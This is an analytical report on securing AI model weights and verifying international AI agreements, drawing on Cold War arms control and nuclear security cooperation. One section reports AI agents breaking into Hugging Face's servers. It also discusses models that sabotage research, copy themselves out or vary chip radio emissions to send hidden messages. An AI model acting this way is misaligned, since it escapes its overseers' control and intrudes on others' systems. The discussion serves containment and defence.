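Keeping weights in a few known places could help states verify a future agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how two governments, such as those of the United States and China, might do this. If the two agreed that a certain model must not carry out cyberattacks, inspectors would have to monitor every running copy, which would be hopeless if copies could spread. If strong security kept the weights inside one data centre, inspectors would have only one place to monitor. Protecting the weights from theft would then help the rival too, provided that it took part in the monitoring.

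Governments might also want to confirm that no training run exceeds an agreed size. They would first have to find the chips. Inspectors could count them and install cameras, or servers in known places could check each chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. A chip that replies within one millisecond can be no more than about 150 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But if someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device can reply in its place.

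The next step is to account for how the chips spend their time. In a hypothetical example, a site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden training run would need 20 million. If inspectors can confirm harmless uses for 70 million, the remaining 17.6 million are too few for a violation. But two such sites would have 35.2 million unexplained chip-hours in total, which the owner might be able to combine for a forbidden run. This evasion becomes easier as methods for training across separate sites improve.

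Limits on data links can close that gap. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips that communicate quickly with one another but have only a slow connection to everything else. The connection can carry text to and from users but not the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors could check the arrangement without seeing any code. A weight enclave's limit on outgoing data works the same way, so a developer that installs one to prevent theft has already built part of what an agreement would need.

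Secured hardware could also let governments test each other's models. The developer loads its weights into a trusted execution environment, and the other government loads its test questions. Only code that both sides have approved can run, and neither side sees the other's material. They can compare attestations to check that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about adding a secure processor to existing chips to confirm that the chips are doing the declared work. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

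Few of these methods were ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Most needed years of research, and they doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. They thought physical inspection could often substitute for missing technology, given enough political will. Tests of what a model can do are also not yet reliable, so two governments could agree that they had tested the right model and still not know whether it was dangerous.

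Attestation also relies on trust in the chip's maker. A rival government has every reason to suspect a signed statement from a chip made by the other side's industry. Inspectors might instead rerun part of a developer's declared work at a data centre, but both governments would have to trust that site, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Some security measures also obstruct verification. Power use is one of the few signs of a chip's activity that an inspector could read without access to the code, but the SL5 draft calls for power equipment that prevents outsiders from reading it. An isolated network also cannot send attestations to a foreign capital. Engineers might solve both problems by placing an agreed sensor inside the shielding and connecting it to a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. A few kilobytes of signed readings would use almost none of the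 data allowed out of the network. RAND's designs already include data diodes, but not for this purpose.

The same secured weights could instead help one country avoid an agreement. Scher and Thiergart point out that cooperation may not be necessary if the United States keeps its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security for weights. The US government could then regulate frontier AI alone, at least for a time. A rival would learn more about which plan the security served from a real offer of inspection than from the hardware.

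### Containing the model itself

A model that acts on its own can also threaten its developer and outsiders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face's servers. Such incidents give every developer a reason to control what its models can access, even if it isn't worried about foreign spies. A rival government shares that interest, since an agent that escapes its owner's control could enter that government's networks too.

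Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat. They say the defences overlap substantially with those against states, because a limit on outgoing data works the same way whether the thief is a person or the model. The shielding may also protect against both, since an advanced model might vary its chips' radio emissions to send a hidden message. The draft contains no measures specific to misbehaving models, though later versions probably will.

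RAND described a suitable test two years before the incident. At SL4, the security team places software beside the weights and has it continually try to copy itself and contact the internet. If it ever succeeds, the weights are not fully isolated. A developer could publish the test results without revealing the pace of its research, and could explain the programme without mentioning a foreign enemy.

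Containment also comes closer to non-offensive defence than theft protection does, because a model without a route to outside systems has a missing link in Møller's sense. But the owner can restore that route very quickly. A foreign government could take well-tested containment as evidence that a developer wants to prevent accidents, but it would have to keep monitoring the connections to know that nobody had opened them on purpose.

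## Soviet defensive restructuring and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces

Between 1986 and 1990 the Soviet Union probably came closer to trying non-offensive defence than any other great power. It first declared its doctrine defensive, which persuaded few people in the West. It then began pulling tanks and river-crossing units out of Eastern Europe, and American intelligence analysts accepted within a year that the change was real. Finally, it signed a treaty that let foreign inspectors count its remaining forces.

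### How defensive ideas reached Moscow

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, when the military took between 15% and 25% of the country's output, according to *Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026). Early in 1986 he told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should aim for "reasonable sufficiency". People disagreed for years about what this meant. *Novoe myshlenie and the Soviet military* (Karasik and Nichols, 1989) describes the phrase as a political tool that the leadership used to divide the military and weaken its opposition to changes in doctrine. The Warsaw Pact declared its doctrine defensive in May 1987. According to Snyder (1988), the Pact's official position was that both alliances should shrink to equal, minimum forces that could not wage an offensive.

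Some of the detail may have come from the peace researchers. In January 1987 an attaché at the Soviet embassy in Bonn invited Lutz Unterseher, who had devised the spider-and-web design, to lunch and asked for his unpublished papers. Unterseher suspected, correctly, that the man worked for the KGB. He decided to let the Soviets have the papers anyway, because he worked only from open sources and wanted Soviet analysts to read them.

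Knight, a friend and collaborator of Unterseher, names two people who could have requested the papers. Andrei Kokoshin was deputy director of a Moscow institute that advised the government on the United States. Lev Mendelevich, a former ambassador to Denmark, had told his staff there to collect Danish and German writing on the subject. Knight could not establish which of them had requested the papers, and found no clear evidence that Kokoshin ever briefed Gorbachev. The strongest evidence of a link comes from the historian Matthew Evangelista, who interviewed Kokoshin in 1990 and concluded that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced him. Kokoshin and a Soviet general, Valentin Larionov, also revived the writings of Aleksandr Svechin, who had argued for defensive strategy in the 1920s. Soviet officers, many of whom had fought Germany, would accept such ideas more readily from a Russian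 than from a German.

The contacts continued at a seminar in Moscow in September 1988. According to Defense & Disarmament Alternatives (1989), a newsletter, the American arms-control specialist Jonathan Dean proposed halving six categories of offensive weapon over ten years. The five categories in the 1990 treaty were all on his list. This doesn't prove that anyone followed his advice, since most planners worried about an armoured attack would have made a similar list.

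Declarations alone did little to reassure sceptics. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR’s “Defensive” Doctrine* compared Gorbachev's promises to earlier Soviet assurances, which had preceded the invasions of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

### The cuts of December 1988

In a speech at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev promised large unilateral cuts in Soviet forces, whatever happened in the arms talks in Vienna (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The main source on what followed is the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), an assessment by American intelligence agencies. The table combines its figures with force totals from the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* and the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*.

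| What Gorbachev promised to cut | Size of the cut | Share of the existing force |
|---|---|---|
| **All Soviet military personnel** | 500,000 | 10% |
| **Soviet troops in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary** | 50,000 | 10% |
| **Soviet tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals** | 10,000 | 23% |
| **Soviet tank divisions in Eastern Europe** | 6 | 43% |
| **Soviet tanks in Eastern Europe** | 5,300 | About 50% |

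The cuts fell most heavily on the forces that would have led an invasion. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault-landing troops, who would have seized key points deep in NATO territory, and assault-crossing units, which would have secured bridgeheads over Western Europe's rivers. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* called such units essential to a blitzkrieg. A defender needs them much less, so removing them resembles Møller's missing-link design.

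A simple count of weapons would have missed most of the effect of the Soviet cuts. William Waldegrave, a British minister, welcomed the cuts but told Parliament that the Warsaw Pact would still lead NATO by 2.5 to 1 in tanks and artillery, down from about 3 to 1 (Hansard, 1988). American analysts, however, thought that losing half its forward tanks would significantly weaken the Pact's ability to attack and considerably lengthen its preparations, while the remaining troops could still hold off NATO until reinforcements arrived. They thought even a large addition of well-equipped infantry would not fully replace the lost armour.

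By 1 September 1989, about halfway through the two-year period, up to 2,800 tanks and the main elements of three tank divisions had left Eastern Europe. The National Intelligence Council judged the withdrawal real, but it differed from what Soviet spokesmen had promised. In January 1989 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had said that the Soviet Union would destroy all 5,000 tanks it then planned to withdraw from Eastern Europe. By July the defence minister was saying that some would go to units in the Soviet Union. Most of the disbanded divisions' guns stayed behind with other divisions, whose artillery battalions were growing from 18 guns to 24.

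The American analysts thought most of this made military sense, and would have expected it if the spokesmen had not promised more. The Soviet Union had no formal obligation to make any of the cuts and could change them as it went along.

### What the treaty added

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), finds that unilateral initiatives are quicker and more flexible than treaties but typically lack cooperative monitoring. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe provided for such monitoring. Earlier talks, begun in 1973, had produced no agreement. NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened new talks in March 1989 and signed the treaty in November 1990. The new talks had a mandate to eliminate the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action, which was roughly what supporters of non-offensive defence had wanted, although they excluded navies and nuclear weapons.

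The treaty limited five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals.

| Equipment | Limit for each alliance | Limit for any one country |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanks** | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| **Armoured combat vehicles** | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| **Artillery pieces** | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| **Combat aircraft** | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| **Attack helicopters** | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The Soviet Union had about 44,000 tanks in this area at the start of 1989, so the country limit required a reduction of about 70%. Limits for particular zones also made it harder to mass forces near a border. An alliance that held its full 20,000 tanks had to keep at least 3,500 of them in storage. Equal ceilings are meant to create the kind of balance that Møller distrusted, so the treaty's choice of equipment and the depth of its cuts did more for stability than parity did.

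Governments had to destroy their surplus equipment or convert it by agreed methods, such as cutting through a tank's hull, and foreign inspectors could watch. Each government also sent the others an annual list of its units, with their locations and equipment. The host could not refuse a set number of short-notice inspections at the listed sites, but it could refuse requests to search other areas. Inspectors had no right to enter a room whose doors were two metres wide or less, because nobody could hide a tank there.

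The treaty covered equipment only as far east as the Urals. Before signing it, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles beyond them. This broke no rule, but it alarmed Western governments, as did a Soviet claim that three army divisions no longer counted towards the treaty's limits because they now belonged to the navy. Western ratification stalled until 1991, when Moscow agreed to count the divisions' equipment and to destroy or convert about 14,500 of the pieces east of the Urals. By the end of 1995, the treaty's members had together destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces inside the treaty area.

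By then both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved, so the treaty balanced two alliances, one of which no longer existed. In 1999 governments agreed on a revised version with national limits, but NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, which ended inspections of its forces, and withdrew in November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine. NATO members then suspended the treaty.

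This is an example of Patell and Guest's type-shift problem, since a later government had different aims from the one that signed the treaty. The size problem also remained, because even if Russia had kept to its limits, it would have had enough equipment to attack a smaller neighbour.

### Did the cuts reassure the West?

*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) compares nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War. Bowen argues that American officials believed a Soviet signal when the leader sending it risked his own political position. The 1988 cuts fit this argument. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious Move on Military Gridlock*, Gorbachev had to override military leaders who had repeatedly opposed any unilateral reduction in order to announce them.

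However, a state can believe that a rival's troop cut is sincere and still distrust the rival. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced a reduction of 1.2 million troops, more than twice as many as Gorbachev's, which angered his own officers. Bowen finds that the Eisenhower administration recognised the cut as a genuine signal of defensive intentions but remained wary, partly because Khrushchev was building up nuclear missiles at the same time. Relations deteriorated within months, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. An AI developer that gave up one offensive capability while visibly building another could expect similar wariness.

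The main rival explanation is economic. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) show that Soviet growth had been falling since 1960 and halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy, even by CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet performance. They argue that these pressures largely produced the new ideas. To separate the influence of ideas from that of economic decline, they look at Soviet hardliners, who faced the same decline but resisted the new thinking.

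If money was the reason, the cuts reveal little about Soviet intentions, because an aggressive government running out of money would have made cuts too. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, had already objected that conventional explanations cannot account for the specific content of the change in Soviet policy. The objection has some force, because a shortage of money better explains why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army than why he gave up river-crossing units.

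The new force structure could also have come from sources other than peace research. Offensive forces are expensive, so a government trying to save money has a reason to cut them first. The National Intelligence Council also noted that Soviet planners had been revising their view of a European war since the 1970s. NATO's cheap and effective anti-tank weapons had made a rapid breakthrough less likely, so the planners had reason to put more infantry and artillery at the front.

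The collapse of the Eastern bloc explains later events better than it explains the West's first reaction. The American assessment used information available on 1 September 1989, more than two months before the Berlin Wall opened, so analysts had concluded while the Warsaw Pact still existed that the Soviet threat was shrinking. They also had other grounds for optimism, since Gorbachev had released dissidents, agreed to abolish a class of nuclear missiles and withdrawn Soviet troops from Afghanistan. Politicians moved more slowly. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2008) show how reluctant the incoming Bush administration was to compromise with Gorbachev.

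Economic decline gave Gorbachev a strong reason to cut Soviet forces, and defensive ideas probably influenced what he cut, though nobody can say by how much. The withdrawals convinced Western analysts that the Soviet army was losing its ability to attack. It is harder to show that they changed Western governments' views of Soviet intentions.

### Yugoslavia and the cost at home

Yugoslavia had adopted something close to Afheldt's territorial web years earlier. After the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, it supplemented its federal army with a Territorial Defence, organised by the republics, that kept weapons in towns and workplaces. These local forces would have resisted an invader throughout the country but could not have marched on a neighbouring capital.

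The Territorial Defence forces could fight inside Yugoslavia, though. As the federation broke up in 1990, the federal army tried to confiscate local weapons stocks. Slovenia kept some of its weapons and used its Territorial Defence to fight the army in 1991. In Croatia and Bosnia, many of the weapons went to Serb militias.

The Yugoslav case shows that a posture harmless to neighbours can still be dangerous at home when a country loses its cohesion. Cohesion was one of Stivachtis's conditions for adopting the doctrine. Territorial defence did not cause the wars there, and the federal army's heavy weapons did much of the destruction. Switzerland also kept weapons close to its citizens, without a similar outcome.

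Strict protection of model weights would burden the employees an AI company vets or excludes, even if a foreign government saw no military threat in the vetting.

### From tanks to model weights

American analysts could follow the Soviet withdrawal before the treaty gave anyone a right to inspect it. They missed some things, including what happened to most of the 1,600 tanks given up by disbanded units in the western Soviet Union, but they saw enough to expect that the West would quickly discover any serious cheating and that Gorbachev would not risk the coming treaty for a small advantage. The same reasoning fails for software because a government has no comparable way to see from outside how many copies of a model exist or what its owner has told it to do.

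On-site inspection would be less useful for model weights than it was for tanks, because a person can carry a copy of the weights in a pocket. A treaty on AI could more plausibly limit chips, power supplies and data links, which inspectors can find and count.

Destruction also works less well for model weights than for tanks. A tank with a severed hull is gone, but a developer that deletes a model in front of witnesses may have another copy. The developer also needs only minutes to reverse a rule about how people use the model. Changes to buildings and wiring are harder to reverse. If a data centre has no fast outside connection, its owner has to install one before the weights can leave quickly, and inspectors may notice the work.

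Moscow needed trains and many months to move its equipment beyond the Urals, whereas model weights can normally cross a border in minutes. A strict limit on outgoing data narrows this difference a little by slowing the transfer, provided that inspectors can check the cables and the disks that staff carry out.

Soviet spokesmen promised to destroy tanks that the army meant to keep, which raised doubts about a withdrawal that was largely real. This mistake is easier for a developer to avoid, by announcing only the limits it is prepared to let others check.

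## Nuclear security cooperation and sharing protection with rivals

The 1990 treaty reduced the forces each side could use to attack. Nuclear powers have occasionally gone further and helped a rival guard weapons that might be used against their own cities. They did so because a stolen warhead, or one fired by a rogue officer, endangers everyone. If a stolen AI model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, a developer or its government would have the same reason to help rivals guard their weights.

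RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes this comparison and accepts that the United States may again find it in its own interest to make its competitors safer. But technical help could also advance Chinese AI, so RAND thinks risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects. The United States has had to decide whether to give similar help with four other countries' nuclear weapons.

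| Recipient | Period | Scale of help | Shared | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union** | From 1962 | A public speech and later talks | The idea of coded locks on warheads | The designs and the codes |
| **Russia** | 1991 to 2014 | Up to $400 million in the first year, and billions of dollars in all | Fences, sensors, secure storage, systems for tracking nuclear material | Weapon designs |
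| **China** | 1994 to 1999 | Five large workshops in two years and a week-long demonstration | Methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material | Coded locks and help with weapon safety |
| **Pakistan** | From 2001 | Almost $100 million by 2007 | Training, helicopters, night-vision goggles, radiation detectors | Coded locks |

### Coded locks and the Soviet Union

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not detonate without the right code, and some versions disable it after several wrong attempts. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe, where allied crews handled some of them under light American guard. That December, a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, knowing that the Soviets would hear of it.

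The speech required no spending and revealed no designs, and it gave Soviet leaders some reassurance that a West German or Turkish crew could not fire an American warhead on its own. In 1971 the American and Soviet governments each agreed to maintain and improve their own arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use. It is hard to know how far the American disclosure changed Soviet practice, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop officers from firing without orders. RAND concludes from the case that contact between experts can be critical to cooperation years later.

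Permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear warheads, are unusually easy to share. Knowing that a warhead has a lock does not help anyone open it. The lock also doesn't make the warhead more powerful or hide the missile that carries it from foreign satellites. Weight protection differs on this last point, because it keeps out a rival's spies as well as terrorists.

### Guarding Russia's nuclear material

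The break-up of the Soviet Union left warheads and bomb material in the hands of institutes that could barely pay their guards. Late in 1991 the US Congress created a programme to help secure them, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. American weapons laboratories began working directly with their Russian counterparts after Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, first visited them in 1992.

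Russia needed the money and the United States wanted to keep bomb material off the black market, so both had something to gain from cooperating. Their scientists also met as equals. Hecker (2026) notes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither had much to learn from the other about the basics. Even so, Russia kept American visitors out of the plants where it assembled warheads, and the two governments argued for years about access to other sites.

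As its economy recovered, Russia needed the money less and became less willing to tolerate foreigners at secret sites. In 2012 it announced that it would not renew the programme's main agreement, and a narrower one replaced it the following year. Relations then collapsed over the annexation of Crimea, and in December 2014 Russia told American officials that it would accept almost no further help in guarding its nuclear material. Russia kept the fences, sensors and trained staff, so much of the security benefit probably remained after the cooperation ended.

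### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The contacts with China are the closest precedent for AI, because they also involved the United States and China, with a large gap in knowledge between them. Hecker gives the fullest first-hand account, but he led Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, so he is also defending his own programme and a laboratory later accused of losing secrets.

Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos and one of the first advocates of PALs, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen and brought a Chinese request for the locks back to Washington. By his account, the Department of Energy refused because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. That reason is puzzling, because the treaty forbids nuclear powers to help "any non-nuclear-weapon State" acquire nuclear weapons, and China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, counts as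 a nuclear power under the treaty's definition. American secrecy law was a firmer obstacle, since it restricts what officials may tell foreign governments about weapon design. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia might have helped China with PALs instead.

Civilian cooperation went more smoothly. After China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, American laboratories began training Chinese scientists to measure and account for nuclear material. Five specialists had completed long stays in the United States by July 1994, and they set up the accounting systems at China's first two nuclear power plants.

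Contacts between weapons scientists were harder to keep separate from intelligence work. In 1990 five Americans toured China's test site and other parts of its weapons complex. Hecker writes that the hosts knew that only two of them were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three had expertise in the subject, but all had links to American foreign intelligence analysis. China let them in anyway, apparently because it wanted the relationship. A less confident host could easily have concluded that security cooperation was a cover for spying.

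Hecker visited in 1994 because he feared that China's bomb material might be as poorly guarded as Russia's. He and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had focused on making their warheads reliable. The warheads apparently had no built-in protection against an accident that set off their conventional explosives at a single point, so safety depended on strict handling rules. The State Department approved exchanges between the laboratories in July, and in October Hecker took four colleagues to the academy in Mianyang that designs China's nuclear weapons.

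During that week China tested a nuclear device without telling its guests. The hosts had said they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. According to research by Hui Zhang that Hecker cites, the test that week demonstrated principles for a more advanced warhead, which later enabled China to put several warheads on one missile. China also claimed to have tested a safer explosive in July 1996, so the hosts had told the truth about part of the programme. Similarly, an AI developer could truthfully describe a project as safety work even if it also made the developer's models more capable.

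American officials worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker wanted to build trust by starting with basic science, and to include weapons safety. The State Department limited the work to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and representatives of six government bodies supervised it. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials and industry a complete system for guarding nuclear material. By then, Hecker says, the laboratories had lost the close ties with China's weapons scientists that had made the programme possible.

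### The espionage accusations

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate Loral and Hughes, two satellite companies that had launched satellites on Chinese rockets. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. An informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about American warheads, including the submarine-launched W-88. The committee's January 1999 report concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American weapons.

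In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

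A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah nevertheless confirmed that espionage had given China classified information about several American warheads. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy the warheads. It advised against ending scientific contacts and called for a separate study of their value. The joint programme was probably not the source, because the informant appeared in 1995, a year before the first workshop, although someone could have passed on information during visits in earlier years.

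Neither government took the panel's advice. American agencies discouraged contact with Chinese scientists, and China cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. When officials on both sides tried to restart the exchanges after 2003, a Chinese general asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Hu Side, who directed the Chinese academy during the exchanges, told Hecker that the wording mattered because the Chinese public had come to believe that the country's famous bomb designers had copied their designs, and even the designers' families had doubts.

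Civilian cooperation continued. American and Chinese agencies improved protection at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, says that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, though experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Stanford University also ran unofficial workshops with Chinese weapons analysts, funded by two American foundations. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes their work between 2014 and 2020, which included better security against nuclear terrorism.

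The break did not isolate China, whose weapons institutes had been working with Russia's since 1992 on science more relevant to weapons than anything the Americans had offered. Hecker found signs that this work continues. With the break, the United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme.

Hecker's account also contains the best argument against him. He believes that Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its weapons academy as a science laboratory along American lines. Much of this knowledge came from universities and published work, and an official checking documents for secrets would have passed it as harmless. China's nuclear capability is now approaching that of the United States and Russia, and this general knowledge may have helped it more than the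 stolen designs did. In AI security, too, the most useful thing to learn from a leading developer might be how it organises its work.

### Pakistan after 2001

After the September 2001 attacks, American officials feared that extremists might obtain a Pakistani warhead, possibly with help from inside the country's armed forces. The *New York Times* reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to prevent this. The money paid for guards' equipment, training in the United States and a training centre in Pakistan that was behind schedule.

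The administration considered offering PALs and decided that the law did not allow it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obstacle in this case because Pakistan first tested a bomb in 1998, too late to count as a nuclear power under the treaty. Pakistani officials also suspected that the American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads. They accepted other equipment but were reluctant to show where they used it, since that would have revealed where they kept their weapons. The Americans therefore could not verify much of the improvement in security.

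A Chinese developer would have similar doubts about an American security chip. Hendrycks and colleagues have publicly suggested that AI companies should claim to have hidden backdoors in their weights, which would give the developer more reason to distrust American security software. Help is easier to accept when it is a design that the recipient can build and inspect for itself.

### What a developer could share

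Knowledge about protecting weights falls roughly into the three groups below. This grouping is inferred from how the measures work, and nobody has tested it on a real exchange.

| | Examples | Main risk of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Security standards, methods of vetting staff, rules requiring two people's approval, procedures for testing whether a network is really isolated | A spy can study the vetting rules before applying for a job |
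| **Exposes one's own defences** | Network plans, names of suppliers, the thresholds that trigger an alarm, results of test break-ins, software flaws still awaiting repair | The rival, or anyone who robs the rival, learns where to attack |
| **Helps a rival hide its progress** | Shielding of radio emissions and power use, secrecy about research methods, ways to disguise the size of a computing site | Governments find it harder to see how close a rival is to a dangerous capability |

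Developers and researchers have already published much of the first group. Anyone in Beijing can read RAND's study of weight theft or the draft SL5 standard, just as anyone in Moscow could read McNaughton's speech. Publication also avoids most legal trouble, because American export rules largely exempt public information.

Advice from private companies is riskier. The US government accused Loral and Hughes of breaking its rules on arms exports. Neither company sold missiles, but there were claims that China had gained a "significant benefit" in the reliability of the rockets it used to launch satellites, and so indirectly of its missiles. Loral paid $14 million and Hughes $32 million. An American AI company that helped a Chinese competitor investigate a break-in could face a similar accusation, because the fix might also let the competitor run its training more reliably.

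A published standard also has limits. A developer can learn from it to restrict outgoing data, but not which of its thousands of connections someone forgot to close. The nuclear laboratories solved such problems by visiting each other's sites for years, and a spy scandal ends that kind of contact. Some published advice, such as using confidential computing, also requires advanced chips that a Chinese developer may be unable to buy because the United States restricts their export to China.

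Published standards can also include measures from the table's last row. A rival that follows the SL5 draft in full becomes harder to observe as well as harder to steal from. So governments that wanted to share protection and still be able to observe each other could leave the draft's shielding and power equipment out of any joint standard.

### When better protection abroad makes everyone safer

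Sharing protection with a rival makes most sense if a theft from any developer would be dangerous. Suppose two rival developers hold equally dangerous models. One has a 1% chance of losing its model to terrorists in a given year, and the other, with weaker security, has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that terrorists get at least one model is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%.

| | First developer's risk | Second developer's risk | Chance of at least one theft |
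|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting position** | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| **The first developer makes its own security perfect** | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| **The first developer helps the second to halve its risk** | 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| **The second developer publishes its weights** | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In this invented case, the well-protected developer can do little more at home to make its country safer. Helping its rival removes about five times as much of the danger as perfecting its own security would.

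The argument fails for models with published weights (bottom row), because nobody needs to steal them. Several leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot, publish their weights, so protecting those models could matter only between the end of training and release. The argument is stronger for models that developers withhold, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of what hackers might do with it. If Chinese developers began to withhold their most dangerous models on the same grounds, Washington would have much more reason to care how well those companies guarded them.

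A further difficulty is that an intelligence agency that gets warnings from inside a rival's network will lose them if the rival's security improves. Suppose terrorists with a stolen model would do 1,000 units of damage. Cutting the chance of a theft from 10.9% to 5.95% would then prevent about 50 units of expected damage, so sharing is worthwhile only if the lost intelligence is worth less than that. The agency knows what its access is worth, but the public would suffer the harm from an attack. Each government probably also wants to know what the other's models can do, and may already be trying to infiltrate the other's developers.

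The PAL disclosure involved no such sacrifice, and cooperation with Russia and China gave the United States a better view of their programmes. Help with securing weights would have the same effect only if it included visits or inspections.

An offer of help could also be a signal in the sense used in formal models, but a weak one if it came from a leading developer. A leader has little use for a follower's weights, so even one that wants to dominate loses almost nothing by making them harder to steal. The leader's intelligence services would lose more, so a rival could reasonably take the offer as a sign that those services do not control the company's security programme. This reassurance is narrower but still has some value.

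### Exchange among competing companies

Commercial rivals already share some security knowledge. In July 2024, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others founded the Coalition for Secure AI, which develops public guidance on securing AI systems. Staff of competing developers also contributed to RAND's study on securing model weights and to the SL5 draft.

These companies have practical reasons to cooperate. They share some suppliers, so a warning from one victim can protect the others, and a serious theft from any of them would probably bring stricter rules for all. Shared guidance is also much less sensitive than a list of a company's own weaknesses. The visible output of this cooperation is mostly general methods, which belong to the low-risk group in the table. There is little public evidence that any of these companies helps a competitor defend particular weights.

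The cooperation is also largely among American companies under the same government. It suggests that commercial competition does not greatly hinder the sharing of methods, but it is little guide to a rivalry in which either side may steal from the other. The nuclear laboratories had government permission, common scientific interests and friendships going back to the 1960s, yet a dispute about espionage still ended their exchanges.

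### The US-China dialogue on AI

Chinese and American documents show some common ground on the dangers of AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages. It found at least moderate overlap in every major category of risk it tracked except privacy, and strong overlap on how much users should be able to learn about an AI system. But the documents were collected in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that his successor has revoked. Agreement that AI systems should be reliable and transparent also doesn't imply agreement that both countries should guard their model weights.

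The closest official statement came in May 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The same shared interest led to the Nunn-Lugar programme. The article also reports that the White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. An American official who proposed joint work on weight protection would therefore be offering security advice to a country that his own government accuses of theft.

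Negotiations between the US and China in September focused on AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and that chip export controls were not up for negotiation. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but it also excluded the hardware that the strongest protection depends on. At their summit in Washington later that week, the two presidents agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both and that the next round of talks is due in November. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber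 and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

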